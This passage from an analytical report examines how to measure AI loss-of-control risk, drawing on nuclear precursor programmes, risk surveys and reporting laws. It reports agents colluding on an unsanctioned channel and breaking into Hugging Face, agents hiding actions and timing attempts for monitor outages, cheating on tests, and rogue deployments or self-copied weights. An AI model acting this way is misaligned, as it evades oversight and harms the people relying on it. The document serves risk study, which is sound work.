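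The same problem affects models of risk that multiply many probabilities. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop of 22 experts and found that most current models assume their inputs are independent, usually without justification. Dropping the assumption takes a lot of work, because the number of pairs that might be correlated grows much faster than the number of inputs, from 10 pairs with five inputs to 45 with ten.

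### What years without an event can show

The developer could estimate the underlying rate to within about 3% from 3,650 independent losses of instances in a year, leaving aside losses that nobody reports. At the wider levels, there are no events to count, so the estimate depends on how much an analyst can learn from their absence.

If losses of control occur at a constant average rate *r*, the chance of none during an exposure *T* is exp(−rT). That chance falls to 5% when rT reaches about 3, so analysts use 3/T as a 95% upper bound on the rate. If four years have passed without society losing control of a system, the bound is 0.75 a year. At that rate, the chance of a loss in the following year would be 53%, so four years without one don't show that the risk is low.

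Dividing by a larger-looking exposure doesn't help. Suppose that throughout those four years there were five developers, each with 10 million sessions a day.

| Exposure | Amount without an event | 95% upper bound | Bound for the whole world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 4 | 0.75 per year | 0.75 per year |
| Developer-years | 20 | 0.15 per developer-year | 0.75 per year |
| Sessions | 73 billion | 1 per 24 billion sessions | 0.75 per year |

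"Less than one loss per 24 billion sessions" and "less than 0.75 losses a year" are equivalent here, but the first sounds far more reassuring. The five developers would have to operate for 6,000 years without a loss to show from experience alone that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 per developer-year, the benchmark that US regulators use for reactor core damage.

Even the weak bound of 0.75 a year depends on a constant rate, and AI systems change quickly. If the rate doubled every year as the models became more capable, the first year's rate would be only an eighth of the fourth's, and the four years together would count as 1.9 years of experience with the latest models. The bound would rise to 1.6 a year for the fourth year and 3.2 for the coming year. Better safeguards could have lowered the rate instead, but we can't tell which happened from a record without events. Wisakanto and colleagues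 also point out that an AI system can itself discover and exploit ways of failing that nobody knew about. Years of safe operation by systems that had not found them provide little evidence about a system that can.

The bound also assumes that someone would have noticed any event. People might well notice that society can't stop an AI system, but a careful thief can copy a model's weights without leaving obvious traces. If developers detect only half of weight thefts, the upper bound on the rate of theft doubles.

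### Reactors, sites and fleets

Nuclear regulators also had to choose a unit for their safety goals, and most chose the single reactor, largely because analysts assessed each reactor separately. *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026) summarises practice reported by more than twenty national organisations. Many countries use a core damage frequency of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year as a benchmark, though several accept 1 in 10,000, especially for existing plants.

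The 2011 accidents at Fukushima Dai-ichi exposed the weakness of this approach by showing that one event can affect several reactors on a site, along with other sources of radioactivity such as pools of spent fuel. Regulators have since taken more interest in the risk from whole sites. The United Kingdom's targets for deaths among the public apply to a site, while South Korea's apply to each reactor unit. South Korea's criterion for early deaths is 5 in 10 million a year, so six units on one site that each just met it could have a combined figure of 3 in a million a year.

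Accidents are more frequent across a fleet than at a single reactor. If 400 reactors each had a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, the fleet would have a core damage accident about once every 25 years. A plant manager could reasonably call the risk at one plant remote while a government planned for an accident somewhere in the fleet within a generation.

A Dutch rule treats one large accident as worse than many small ones. The permitted frequency of an accident that kills *n* people off the site is 1 in 1,000 divided by *n* squared, for *n* above ten. An accident that kills 100 people must therefore be a hundred times rarer than one that kills ten. A similar rule for AI would give failures with a common cause more weight than the same number of separate failures, which a plain rate per session or per developer can't do.

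Some engineers also criticize core damage frequency. In *On the Optimistic Bias of Core Damage Frequency*, Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021) distinguish its use as a historical measure from its use as a prediction for one reactor. The historical measure is the industry's total number of core damage events divided by its total reactor-years. The prediction has to come from a model, because in practice a reactor suffers core damage at most once. The usual model multiplies the rate of initiating events, such as equipment failures, by the fraction of time that the reactor's protections are unavailable. This works only if initiating events are no more common when the protections are unavailable. Wortman and colleagues argue that this condition rarely holds, that assuming it does makes reactors look safer than they are, and that regulators should stop using the metric.

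Most of the regulators that Gordon and colleagues cover still use it, but the criticism is more serious for AI, because an agent might time its attempts for when the monitor is down. Suppose agents attempt something harmful 100 times a year, and the monitor is down 1% of the time. The usual calculation gives one unmonitored attempt a year. If the agents can tell when the monitor is down and are 50 times as active during outages, about 34 of the 100 attempts are unmonitored. The developer's estimate would then be too low by a factor of about 34, even if the developer had measured both the number of attempts and the monitor's reliability correctly.

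### Published estimates and the events behind them

Several groups have estimated risks that readers might associate with loss of control. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) asked the most direct question in *AI and the Future of National Security*. They surveyed 111 people, mostly current or former US officials, on the probability that AI operates outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%.

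A quantitative assessment posted in June 2026 used a bow-tie diagram, which places threats on the left, an undesired event in the middle and consequences on the right, with barriers along the lines between them. The event was loss of human control over advanced AI with "autonomous strategic agency", and its median probability by 2070 was 12.8%.

Other estimates concern later harms. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among 1,321 respondents. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about two narrower events: an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and an AI-related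 catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The panel assessed the second separately for slow and rapid progress in AI.

To compare the answers, the last column of the table gives the constant annual rate that would produce each of them.

| Source | Event | Period | Median | Constant annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | AI operates outside human control | Ten years | 33% | 4% |
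| Bow-tie assessment of June 2026 | Humans lose control of advanced AI | To 2070 | 12.8% | 0.3% |
| Grace and colleagues | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | None stated | 5% | Cannot be calculated |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | To the end of 2050 | 62% | 4% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Over 10% of humanity killed, slow progress | To 2050 | 1% | 0.04% |
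| Forecasting Research Institute | Over 10% of humanity killed, rapid progress | To 2050 | 5% | 0.2% |

The annual rates span a factor of about 100, mostly because they are for different events. Even the two estimates of about 4% a year describe different things. The 62% estimate covers AI errors in critical infrastructure, cyberattacks and military systems. These could kill 50 people while humans kept full control of the AI, and a system could also operate outside human control for some time without killing anyone.

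Estimates also depend on who makes them. For the event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, members of the public gave a median of 35%, and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) gave 70%. The audience at a Harvard event on AI risk put extinction or disempowerment at about 50%, ten times the median among AI researchers. That audience was self-selected, and it answered a slightly different question more than two years after the researchers did.

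The security officials' 33% is hard to interpret because "outside human control" doesn't specify a scope level. The survey closed on 15 July 2026, six days before OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Someone who read the phrase as covering any single agent could now say that the event has already happened, while someone who took it to mean that no government can stop the system could still answer 1%. The answers clustered towards both ends of the scale, which could mean that respondents had different events in mind or that they disagreed about the same one. Most of the same respondents put the chance that AI kills more than 10 million people before 2050 below 10%, which suggests that many of them were thinking of a loss of control that falls well short of catastrophe.

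The survey also isn't representative of US security officials. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited through professional networks and sent 350 invitations. People who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer over 70 questions about it.

None of these estimates covers the escape of a model's weights or the loss of a developer's deployment. METR judged a minimal rogue deployment plausible but did not estimate how often one would occur.

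### Where the 12.8% came from

The bow-tie assessment deserves a closer look because it appears to derive its result from a detailed model. It lists six threats, such as an AI that improves itself rapidly or one that disables its off switch. Each threat has a starting probability and two or three barriers, and each barrier has a probability of failing when needed. For rapid self-improvement, the calculation is

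0.15 × 0.60 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.016,

where 0.15 is the chance that the threat arises and the other figures are failure probabilities for containment, limits on computing power and alignment techniques. The six results add up to about 12.4%. The published median is slightly higher because the simulation drew each input from a range instead of using its central value.

The inputs come from surveys, policy reports and philosophers' own odds of an AI catastrophe, not from measured failure rates. The assessment's notes repeatedly list a value as "inferred" from a source that does not contain the figure. The failure rate for containment, for example, rests partly on accounts of role-playing experiments in which a person pretending to be an AI tried to talk a guard into releasing it. The assessment derives its 18% for power-seeking AI from the researchers' median of 5% for extinction, so it uses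 a forecast of the final harm to estimate the probability of an earlier event. It also presents its agreement with expert opinion as support, although expert opinion was already among the inputs.

How the diagram is drawn also affects the result. Deliberate misuse of AI by people has the lowest starting probability of the six threats, at 10%, yet it contributes a fifth of the total, more than any threat except deceptive AI. This is mainly because it has two barriers while the others have three. Adding a third barrier with a 50% failure rate to the diagram would halve its contribution, even if nothing in the world had changed.

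The assessment's 90% interval, 11.3% to 14.4%, is narrow for such uncertain inputs because the simulation varied each input independently, so high values for some tended to cancel low values for others. When the researchers moved the starting probabilities of all six threats up or down together, the result ranged from 8.2% to 17.9%. They also assumed that barriers fail independently. If the barriers against each threat instead failed together as often as their individual failure rates allow, the same central inputs would give about 38%, far above the published interval.

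### Whether the risk can be quantified

Some researchers think such exercises are premature. Carlucci and colleagues considered quantitative modelling for their generic AI company and decided against it. They think the method works reasonably well for cyberattacks because the standard MITRE ATT&CK catalogue lists the steps attackers take, and decades of intelligence help analysts estimate the chance of success at each step. For loss of control, they write, "every stage of this pipeline breaks down". They think it lacks a comparable list of steps and a record of past catastrophes, and that tests of how often models choose to misbehave are too immature to supply the numbers.

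They rejected bow-ties, fault trees and event trees for a different reason. These methods trace an accident to a failed part or a triggering event, but there may be neither when a company gradually loses control of its code. Barrett and colleagues find the same objection elsewhere in the literature, though some of these critics want new forms of probabilistic assessment rather than abandoning it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix and colleagues, 2025) contains no estimate of likelihood.

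Wisakanto and colleagues accept much of this. Nobody can yet divide a neural network into parts and combine their known failure rates, as engineers can with a power grid's generators, transformers and cables. The researchers still argue for adapting probabilistic risk assessment to AI, because decisions about AI already rest on assumptions about risk that people seldom write down. In their framework, assessors trace paths from an AI system's abilities to harm, place likelihood and severity in broad bands, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each judgement so that critics can challenge particular assumptions.

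*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) makes a related argument for numerical estimates. A prediction that AI will "significantly" increase a risk is hard to prove wrong, so people learn little from it. The proposed method estimates how often a chain of events begins, how likely it is to finish and how much harm results. But the paper's worked example is cyberattacks, where Carlucci and colleagues agree that there is some basis for such estimates.

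*Dark Speculation* (2025) borrows a model from insurance, the compound Poisson process, in which the total harm up to time *t* is

L(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t).

*N(t)* is the number of events by time *t*, and each *Z* is the harm from one of them. An analyst can use this model to compare levels with very different frequencies. If each of the coding agent's 3,650 lost sessions cost $1,000, the expected harm would be $3.65 million a year. If losing the whole deployment cost $10 billion and happened once a century, the expected harm would be $100 million a year. But the analyst has to list the possible events before assigning frequencies to them, and no one can foresee everything a new AI model will do once it is in use.

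The two camps' views are closer than their papers suggest. Sean Fillingham and Jakub Kryś, who co-wrote the paper by Carlucci and colleagues, and Anna Katariina Wisakanto all helped write *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. It treats how to structure risk models, choose evidence and test results as unsolved problems worth working on. The EU Code requires developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues note that the Code doesn't define this and that experts haven't agreed on what it is.

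The objections are also stronger at some levels than at others. The lack of precedents is a strong objection to estimating how often society will lose control, but a developer with thousands of runaway sessions a year has plenty of precedents at the instance level. A developer's deployment falls in between. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) recommends trying to quantify how likely each of the most promising control methods is to succeed. A company could do this by having testers attempt harmful actions and counting how many the monitors catch. The results would replace some of the guesses in a bow-tie diagram with measurements, but they would not show how often a real agent would attempt such actions or whether it would wait for the monitor to fail.

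At the widest levels, assessors can probably defend only broad frequency bands at present. Suppose they conclude that each of five developers loses control of its deployment somewhere between once in 1,000 years and once in 100 years. The chance of at least one such loss within ten years is then between 5% and 39%. If the evidence supports the band, assessors can reject a claim that the risk is negligible, but the range is too wide for checking whether a company meets a precise limit.

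## How far a loss at each level is from catastrophe

Control can fail at any one of the four levels (a session, the weights, the deployment or society) without failing at the others, so we can't measure how far a loss is from catastrophe by counting the levels left. Each "no" in the table comes with a case in which the first loss happens without the second.

| Control lost over | Is an instance out of control? | Is a copy of the weights outside? | Has the developer lost its deployment? | Is society unable to stop the system? |
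|---|---|---|---|---|
| An instance | Yes | No: a runaway job deletes files but copies no weights | No: all other sessions respond | No: an administrator kills the job |
| The weights | No: a thief runs the copy and controls it | Yes | No: the developer can still halt its own service | No: police seize the only stolen copy |
| The deployment | No: each session obeys, but staff can't keep up with the changes | No: the files stay on the developer's servers | Yes | No: the cloud provider disconnects the developer |
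| Society | No: hospitals depend on a system that obeys every command | No: the hospitals' system runs only on known servers | No: nobody can stop strangers' copies of a published model | Yes |

If companies and governments together cannot stop a particular system, its developer cannot stop it either, because the developer is one of those companies. But a loss of control at a broader level doesn't always imply one at a narrower level, because the levels differ in what has escaped as well as in who might stop it. For example, a worm that runs on a published model may be impossible to remove even though the company that published the model still fully controls its own service.

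If an employee sells the coding agent's weights to a criminal group, every session may still obey its user, in both the developer's data centres and the group's, so a monitor for misbehaving agents will detect nothing.

In the July attack on Hugging Face, agents misbehaved on a large scale, but the weights apparently stayed secure. *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (Ozer, Erenay and Berber, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned channel, and that around 700 of them then took part in the intrusion. There is no public report that any of OpenAI's weights left the company. METR's minimal rogue deployments would also not need a copy of the weights outside the developer's servers.

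Society can also lose its ability to stop a system that never escapes, through dependence or, at the extreme, gradual disempowerment.

### Scope, severity and recovery

A loss with a wider scope isn't always more harmful. Booth (2026) notes in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the immediate consequences of the July attack were limited, but similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. The number of agents and their actions could have been the same in each case.

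Suppose one instance of the coding agent cuts power to two million people while working on the control software of a regional grid. An engineer ends the session within minutes, but the grid takes a day to restart and the outage costs $2 billion. Suppose also that an employee takes a copy of the weights home, and police seize the drive before anyone runs it. The investigation costs $20 million. The power cut involved a single session but cost a hundred times as much as the leak. But the power cut is over, whereas the developer can never be certain that the employee made no second copy.

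Stix and colleagues use two measures, severity and persistence, to try to describe harm and recovery separately. They reviewed 130 works from academia, think tanks and government agencies. They counted a passage as a scenario only if it explained in detail how events led to the outcome, and as loss of control only if it fitted at least one of four definitions from governance documents. That left 40 scenarios, but only 12 gave enough detail to estimate the economic cost, which the researchers used as a proxy for both measures. They reasoned that an event costs more if it affects more people, affects them more badly, or takes longer to interrupt. They found existing cost estimates for half of the scenarios and made their own rough calculations for the rest.

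The costs ran from $30 billion to $550 trillion, the figure for human extinction. To fit this range on a scale from 0 to 100, Stix and colleagues used logarithms:

position = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴).

A step of ten points means that the cost is about thirty times higher. The researchers then divided the scale into three degrees.

| Degree | Harm | Containment | Scenarios |
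|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, costing less than about $1.4 billion | Easy | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage or suffering | Difficult and perhaps very costly, but possible | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | The worst possible, such as human extinction | Impossible | 4 |

The lower boundary comes from a 2011 US government assessment of national risks, which set a $1 billion threshold for cyberattacks on data. Stix and colleagues adjusted that threshold for inflation. None of the 12 scenarios fell below it, so they concluded that "loss of control" should not cover deviations. This would exclude every AI incident known when they wrote in 2025.

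The method's main weakness is that it uses the same cost to measure severity and persistence, so every scenario gets the same score on both. Stix and colleagues acknowledge this and think the two are nearly equivalent for the scenarios they plotted, but severity and persistence differ for the power cut and the leak. The power cut would score 63 on both measures and count as bounded loss of control, although an engineer ended the session within minutes. Nobody can confirm that the leak is over, yet it would score 50 and count as a deviation.

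The boundary is also debatable. The same US assessment set a lower threshold of $100 million for cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. A $500 million power cut caused by an agent would exceed that threshold even after adjusting for inflation, but Stix and colleagues would class it as a deviation. The lack of small scenarios may also be weak evidence about the risk, since people who write about the dangers of future AI have little reason to describe a minor incident in detail.

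Other choices affected which large scenarios appear. Stix and colleagues note that extinction is unusually easy to put a price on, which may help explain why it accounts for four of the 12. They left out human disempowerment because its nature is too uncertain, so the slow ways for society to lose control are missing. Because they didn't estimate likelihoods, their degrees describe how bad an outcome is but not how likely one degree is to lead to the next, though they think some deviations could be early signs of something worse.

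### How nuclear regulators score near misses

The distance between a loss of control and catastrophe has three parts: the probability that catastrophe follows the loss, the barriers that still stand, and the time left to act. Time matters because two losses with the same probability of catastrophe can require different responses. If thieves need three months to retrain a stolen model before it becomes dangerous, police have three months to find it, whereas the engineer's runaway job was finished in forty minutes.

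Nuclear regulators have calculated conditional probabilities of this kind for decades. In 1978 a review group advised the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to analyse events that might have led to serious accidents. The Commission set up a programme to do this after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024).

Plant operators have to report certain events to the NRC. In recent years a national laboratory has screened 100 to 200 of these reports a year and rejected about 85% of them. For each remaining event that needs a detailed analysis, an analyst marks the failed equipment as failed in a computer model of the plant, then calculates the probability that more equipment would have failed and the core would have been damaged. A second analyst checks the work, and if the event counts as a precursor, the operator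 has 30 days to comment.

If something has happened to the reactor, such as an automatic shutdown, the result is a conditional core damage probability, meaning the probability of core damage given that event. If staff only find that a safety system was out of order, the result is the increase in the probability of core damage over the time the system was unavailable. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, an event of either kind generally counts as a precursor if the result is at least 1 in a million, an important precursor if it is at least 1 in 10,000, and a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

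The scores depend heavily on which barriers remain. In July 2024 a reactor at the South Texas Project lost its outside power supply, and its emergency generators and backup water pumps started. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) gives a core damage probability of 4 in a million. The Catawba 2 reactor also lost outside power in February 1996, but a faulty breaker kept one emergency generator from supplying power for almost two and a half hours. The NRC put the probability at 2 in 1,000, 500 times as high. Some of that gap may come from differences in the plants and in the models used, but a simple count would treat the two power losses as equal.

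Core damage does not necessarily harm the public. Gordon and colleagues describe three levels of nuclear assessment. Level 1 ends at core damage, Level 2 at a large release of radioactivity, and Level 3 at deaths and other harm outside the plant. Level 3 assessments are less common because they also require a model of what happens off the site. At a plant that just met the US benchmarks for core damage and for a large early release, about one core damage accident in ten would lead to such a release. An event with a 1 in 1,000 chance of core damage would then have a 1 in 10,000 chance of a large early release.

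*WGRISK Technical Session* (Ferrante, 2026) recommends measuring the risk of new kinds of reactor at two points. The early measure would be specific to each design and would detect trouble while staff can still prevent a radioactive release. The later one would apply to any design and would estimate how often the radiation dose at the plant's boundary exceeds a set limit. AI regulators could similarly pair the rate of runaway sessions, which depends on how a developer builds its agents, with an assessment of whether governments could stop a system, which would apply to any developer.

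### What a precursor programme for AI would need

An AI regulator would first have to choose an event equivalent to core damage in a nuclear reactor, such as a copy of the weights running where nobody can delete it, or a rogue deployment surviving a determined effort to shut it down. Companies would then have to report events that might lead to the chosen event, including those their safeguards stopped.

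Reports of blocked attempts matter because the same number of escapes can come from very different situations. Bouke writes the probability that an agent escapes its approved scope on a given attempt as

e = a × b,

where *a* is the probability that it tries an action outside that scope and *b* is the probability that such an action takes effect. Suppose one company's agents try 10 times a year and succeed half the time, while another's try 1,000 times and succeed once in 200. Both companies record five escapes. But if their barriers stopped working, the first would have 10 escapes a year and the second 1,000. The second company relies far more on its barriers, and the number of escapes doesn't reveal this.

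Existing evidence rarely allows this separation. In 20 of the 22 incidents Bouke collected, the agent's surroundings allowed an action outside its approved scope to take effect. Reports of blocked attempts are probably rare because there is little to report. Of the 102 agent safety evaluations Bouke also examined, 87 recorded such effects or violations of the task's rules, but none reported everything needed to estimate how the risk builds up across attempts.

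The regulator would also need a model of each developer's deployment, with a probability for every barrier. The model could follow the format of the chains of events in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. Ozer and colleagues used a similar chain to model the July attack, but they assumed the inputs, and there is no real-world frequency to check their results against. The NRC can draw on decades of equipment-failure records. A reactor's design also seldom changes much, but a developer might have to revise the model of its deployment every time it released a new AI system.

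The calculation is also harder for agents than for machines. Suppose four barriers stand between a misbehaving session and a copy of the weights on an outside server, and each fails independently once in 100 attempts. The chance that all four fail is 1 in 100 million, far below the NRC's threshold for a precursor. Once a session has got past two of them, the chance that the other two fail is 1 in 10,000, which is high enough to count as an important precursor.

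Getting past two barriers is evidence that an agent is unusually capable or that the barriers are weaker than the developer thought, and this estimate ignores that evidence. If each of the two remaining barriers has a 1 in 5 chance of failing against this agent, the chance that both fail is 1 in 25, which is 400 times the estimate. Engineers learn much less from a broken pump about whether the next pump will work, unless the two share a fault.

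### Routes that bypass the instance

Even a perfect score for every misbehaving session would miss accidents that don't begin with one. Take the 3,650 instance losses a year from the earlier example, and suppose that one in ten million of them ends with society unable to stop a system. The expected frequency by that route is

3,650 × 0.0000001 = 0.000365 a year,

or about once in 2,700 years. Suppose that all other routes add 0.001 a year. These could include thieves taking the weights, strangers losing control of a published model, staff gradually losing track of what agents change, or people becoming too dependent on a system to switch it off. The total is then 0.001365 a year, and the route through instance losses accounts for about 27% of it.

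If one in a million instance losses escalates instead, that route contributes 0.00365 a year, which raises the total to 0.00465 and makes up about 78% of it. The developer counts the same number of runaway sessions in both cases.

| Share of instance losses that escalate | Through instance losses, per year | By other routes, per year | Share through instance losses | Reduction in total risk if instance losses halve |
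|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 0.000365 | 0.001 | 27% | 13% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.00365 | 0.001 | 78% | 39% |

A developer with a limited budget would want to know which row is correct, because it might do better to spend on protecting its weights if the first is correct and on preventing runaway sessions if the second is. Each accident here is assigned to only one route, so an agent that copies its own weights counts under instance losses and a human thief under the others. The figures are invented, and they leave out the step from society-level loss to catastrophe. If half of the society-level losses from each route became catastrophic, every frequency would halve but each route's share would stay the same.

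The developer cannot tell from data on runaway sessions which row is correct. If none of the 3,650 losses in a year escalates, the 95% upper bound on the share that do is 3 divided by 3,650, or about 1 in 1,200. This is about 8,000 times higher than 1 in 10 million. To lower the bound to 1 in 10 million, the developer would need to observe 30 million losses without an escalation. At this rate, that would take about 8,200 years, far longer than the developer would use any one model.

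Analysts who start at the instance level have a good idea of how often losses occur but have to guess how often one leads to something worse. Starting at the level of society avoids that extrapolation, but there are no events to count. The earlier upper bound of 0.75 a year, from four years without a society-level loss, is about 550 times the lower total in the example.

Counting an intermediate event can reduce the guesswork. Suppose that in one of every 100 runaway sessions, the agent also gains access to a system its task didn't require. The developer would see about 36 such cases a year, enough to estimate their frequency and notice a large change. If all escalations pass through this stage, a probability of 1 in 10 million per runaway session becomes 1 in 100,000 per case of unauthorised access. The analyst still has to guess that figure, but the guess covers fewer steps. This method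 doesn't help with theft or dependence, which need their own measures.

### Whether many small incidents predict a large one

Safety managers often picture accidents as a pyramid, with many minor incidents at the bottom and a few deaths at the top, which suggests that fewer minor incidents will mean fewer deaths. If the same relationship held for AI, developers could estimate the risk of catastrophe by measuring minor incidents.

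Some large accidents follow smaller ones. In April 1978 the Three Mile Island 2 reactor shut down automatically, and its steam relief valves then failed to close at the right pressure. The NRC lists this as a significant precursor, and the same reactor suffered core damage the following year. But the NRC set up its precursor programme in response to that accident, so it scored the 1978 event in hindsight. Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, had at least four significant precursors between 1980 and 2002 without a core damage accident. A significant precursor therefore shows where safety is weak without showing that an accident will follow.

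The NRC's recent figures are stronger evidence against relying on counts. Hunter reports that US plants had 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, two of which accounted for about 65% of the total risk. Without those two, the number of precursors would have fallen by less than 3%, but the risk by almost two thirds. As with US runway incursions in 2025, the total may not reflect what happens to the most serious events.

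For AI, small incidents may also have causes that matter little for large ones. According to Bouke, developers' figures imply that agents coordinated outside their approved scope about 47 times as often on tasks they never solved as on tasks they did. In one benchmark that Bouke reviewed, the tests contradicted the instructions, so an agent could pass only by cheating. Cheating fell from 54% to 9% when the agent could stop and refer the task to a person. A developer could therefore greatly reduce its incidents by removing impossible tasks or letting agents give up. That would be worth doing, but it might not affect an agent that hides its actions to pursue its own goal.

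Small incidents are better predictors of a large one when they share its causes and are steps towards it. Yoshua Bengio describes three conditions for loss of control in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026): a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. All three were present in the July attack, so it is much better evidence about a larger loss than hundreds of chatbots lying about their work. The panel, which the UN General Assembly established, doesn't predict a severe loss of control, but it also doesn't treat the uncertainty as a reason to think AI systems will stay controllable.

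### Warning levels based on behaviour

The Institute for Security and Technology has tried to judge how far away catastrophe is by looking at how AI systems behave, without estimating probabilities. Its report *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, February 2026) adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of threats. It uses seven kinds of behaviour as indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of the wrong goal, and gradual drift away from safe behaviour. It also defines warning levels from 0 to 5, partly modelled on the United Kingdom's terrorism threat levels.

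| Level | Main signs |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indicators in research, testing or real use |
| 1, low | Indicators only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings about the same indicator |
| 3, high | Consistent incidents across different uses, or two or more indicators together |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
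| 5, emergency | Failure of control mechanisms, including containment, with large-scale harm that corrective measures cannot stop |

The most important boundary is between Levels 3 and 4. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma explains that it depends on whether people can still reverse the situation. They can intervene and change course at Level 3, but may start to lose that ability at Level 4. This makes the scale more useful than an incident count, because it covers whether people can recover as well as how often incidents happen.

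The levels combine several criteria that don't always increase together. The July attack took place during a controlled evaluation, which suggests Level 1, but it was an isolated incident that affected a real company, which suggests Level 2. Some agents also tried to conceal their actions, and the attack did measurable harm, both signs of Level 4. The Institute has placed three of the summer's incidents at Level 2, but another analyst could use the same table to defend a different level.

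The scale also depends partly on how widespread the incidents are, so, like a count of incidents, it can be a poor measure of the distance from catastrophe. If one agent in a power company got past every barrier except a final human approval, the incident could be rated Level 2 because it is isolated. Thousands of chatbots that deceive customers and cost them money could raise the warning towards Level 4, even though their developer could switch them all off within a minute.

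Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Future systems may cause a loss of control in unforeseen ways. By Level 4 these systems may already be in wide use, and at the most serious levels they may act too fast for people to intervene after detecting a problem. The paper takes no position on the current level.

Because all seven indicators concern the behaviour of AI systems, the scale also misses most of the routes that don't involve misbehaving instances. For example, if a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the world's most capable model and the model did exactly what its new owners asked, the theft would not raise the warning level.

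## Which level should trigger a duty to report or act

The main laws disagree on the theft of a model's weights, which the Institute's warning scale would miss. A developer that discovered a theft before anyone was hurt would have five days to report it under the EU's code of practice, but no duty to report it under California's law. The texts differ in the level at which a duty begins and in how much harm must happen first.

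### What each text counts

Companies that sign the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) agree to assess and reduce the risks of general-purpose AI (GPAI), including loss of control, defined as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The definition doesn't require harm. It comes closest to the weights level, since "model" generally covers every version that contributes to the risk, including versions with few or no safeguards. But the glossary doesn't mention copies, so it doesn't settle whether a single stolen copy counts.

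A company must report "serious incidents", and losing control in this sense doesn't by itself count as one. The deadline depends on the consequences: two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The Code lists the removal of weights from secure storage as a cybersecurity breach, whether an outsider or the model itself took them. The deadline runs from when the company learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved.

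California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The law defines frontier models as those that take more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and it lists four kinds of critical safety incident (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

| Critical safety incident | Level | What else must be true? |
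|---|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to the weights, changes them or takes them | Weights | Death or bodily injury results |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Not specified | Death or bodily injury results |
| A catastrophic risk comes about, for example because a model evades its developer or user | Instance or wider | Harm results, from a risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
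| A model deceives its developer to undermine controls or monitoring | Deployment | It happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk |

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The new text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the same four kinds of incident, and neither state defines loss of control. Developers will have only 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that it has occurred or know enough to reasonably believe it has.

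New York had considered a lower trigger. The bill its legislature passed in 2025 also covered incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", according to the law firm Willkie (2025). The theft of a dangerous model's weights could have met that test before anyone was hurt.

Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. But a theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only after it has caused injury or death. A theft that threatens lives but hasn't yet harmed anyone doesn't trigger the 24-hour deadline, even though a warning would be most useful at that point.

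The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced by US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, has the broadest definition of loss of control. Stix and colleagues quote its list of seven ways an AI system can go wrong, which include acting against its instructions, operating beyond its intended scope and subverting oversight. A single instance could do any of these in one session. Only the last item, a catch-all for other unpredictable behaviour, mentions harm to humanity. Because that item begins with "otherwise", a court might decide that the first six also require harm, but the wording doesn't clearly support that reading. The definition also differs in purpose from the state laws' triggers, because the bill would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely such scenarios are.

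### The same three cases under each text

We can compare the texts using three hypothetical events at the company that sells the coding agent. In the first, one instance posts a harmless comment on a stranger's website without being asked to. In the second, a thief copies the weights, but nobody has been hurt yet. In the third, agents secretly run a few extra instances on the company's servers for three days, until staff find them and shut them down.

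| Text | Comment on an outside website | Theft of weights | Small rogue deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | No report | Report within five days | Report within five days if the agents took or accessed stored weights without permission; otherwise probably none |
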